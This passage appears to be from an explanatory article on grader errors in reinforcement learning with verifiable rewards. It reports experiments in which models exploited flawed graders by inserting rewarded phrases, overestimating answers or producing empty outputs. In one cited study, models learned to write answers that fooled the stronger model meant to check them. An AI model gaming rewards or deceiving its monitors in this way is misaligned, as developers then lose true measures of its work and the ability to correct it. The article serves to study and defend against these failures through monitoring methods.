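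If 20% of all answers are correct, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.4. A pattern whose answers are correct 40% of the time then has a conditional advantage of +0.5, and one whose answers are correct 10% of the time has −0.25. Rewarding the first pattern also rewards some correct answers, while rewarding the second steers the model towards worse answers.

To test this, they trained one OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. The grader passed any answer that contained that model's phrase. These four examples show the range of results.

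| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive value led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because the model picked them up as it learned to solve the sums. Phrases with a negative value did serious damage only if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating those instructions without giving an answer. When the phrase was "let me verify", the model learned to answer correctly without using it.

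Right answers and answers with the phrase both earn the full reward. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start tends to displace the others. This may be why a phrase that is rare at the start does not become common. Once nearly all answers are right, adding the phrase earns no extra reward.

The same grader flaw can therefore ruin one model without affecting another. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the graders that accepted nearly correct numbers, probably because it could already get close to the right answer.

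### How a lower error rate can do more harm

The grader that passed answers containing "python" had a low false-positive rate before training, because few answers contained the word. It still did far more harm than the grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random.

Egashira and colleagues also compared two graders that differed only in the range of wrong answers they passed. One passed near misses on both sides of the correct number, and the other passed only those on one side. The one-sided grader passed strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

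As with the tumour outlines, one-sided errors in a grader don't average out. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the model's arithmetic is slightly unreliable. If the grader accepts any answer from 90 to 110, the safest target is 100. If it accepts only answers from 100 to 110, the safest target is about 105, so the model learns to overestimate.

The effect also depends on how often the flaw produces a false pass. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw and learned almost normally. A right answer always passes, so a model that is right more than half the time earns more reward from its own answers than from a pattern that passes half the time.

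### What occasional correct grading repaired

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the flawed grader with a correct one on some training steps. Where training had plateaued, using the correct grader on one step in ten was enough that improvement was only delayed, not stopped. With "python", using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

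In most cases, the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed grader then passed everything, so its steps taught the models nothing, and all further progress came from the steps with the correct grader. A developer who looked only at the flawed grader's results would see a perfect score throughout.

The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model, with other training algorithms and in repeated runs. But the graders' flaws were all artificial and the task was simple. Gupta and Joshi collected evidence suggesting that graders with natural flaws can cause similar failures. In one study, the grader was a language model that tended to pass answers that began with a typical reasoning phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another such grader, 5 of 10 training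 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Models don't exploit every flaw, however. In a study of coding problems with incomplete tests, wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on other problems was unaffected. The evidence is narrow, since the survey covers 46 studies that trained a model and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family.

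### Why an audit before training can miss the error

If 5% of the photographs in a collection are mislabelled pugs, that share stays the same whatever the model learns from them. In RLVR, the model writes its own examples, so it can make an error more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats the set of wrong answers that a grader would accept as fixed, while training changes how often the model writes them.

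Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a phrase that always makes the grader pass them, and each training step raises the odds of the phrase by 10%. The phrase will appear in 54% of answers after 50 steps and 99% after 100. An audit before training would correctly find it in 1% of answers. If the phrase were in only one answer in 1,000, an audit of 500 answers would have a 61% chance of missing it.

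An audit also can't show which errors the model will exploit, because its average error rate doesn't reflect how often this model produces the pattern or how good its answers with the pattern are. Gupta and Joshi think that audits on a fixed set of answers may understate the risk from real graders, but say that nobody has measured this directly during training. The closest evidence they found comes from a grader without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger.

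### What to monitor during training

The grader's own reward is a poor warning sign, because it rises both when the model improves and when it exploits a flaw. Developers need a small, steady stream of the model's current answers with correct grades, from experts or from a check too slow or expensive to run on everything. Comparing these grades with the grader's rewards gives

Average reward − true accuracy = FP × (1 − p) − FN × p

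When Qwen trained with the grader that passed near misses, nearly all of its answers passed but only about 69% were right, a gap of roughly 31 points. A random sample of 200 answers measures true accuracy to within about 7 points, which is easily enough to detect this gap. Detecting smaller gaps requires larger samples or pooling the results of several steps.

The two error rates also need to be tracked separately, because their effects on the gap can cancel out. If half of the answers are right and both rates are 20%, the gap is zero although J is only 0.6. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of failed answers to a second grader. This adds little work but misses false positives, which did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments and can be found only by checking answers that passed.

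Wrong answers that passed are also worth reading, because a shared phrase or format may reveal the flaw before it spreads. Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for a training reward that levels off near its maximum while accuracy on other tests stays flat. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on varied outputs as a sign of healthy training.

The correct grades must come from a source that doesn't share the grader's weakness, and the same requirement applies to a clean set. In one study in the survey, models trained with a reasoning model as the grader learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model meant to check them.

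Monitoring has to continue after a grader is repaired. In another study from the survey, researchers retrained a language-model grader to reject the phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses caused by false positives stopped. A new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired graders between 9% and 31% of the time.
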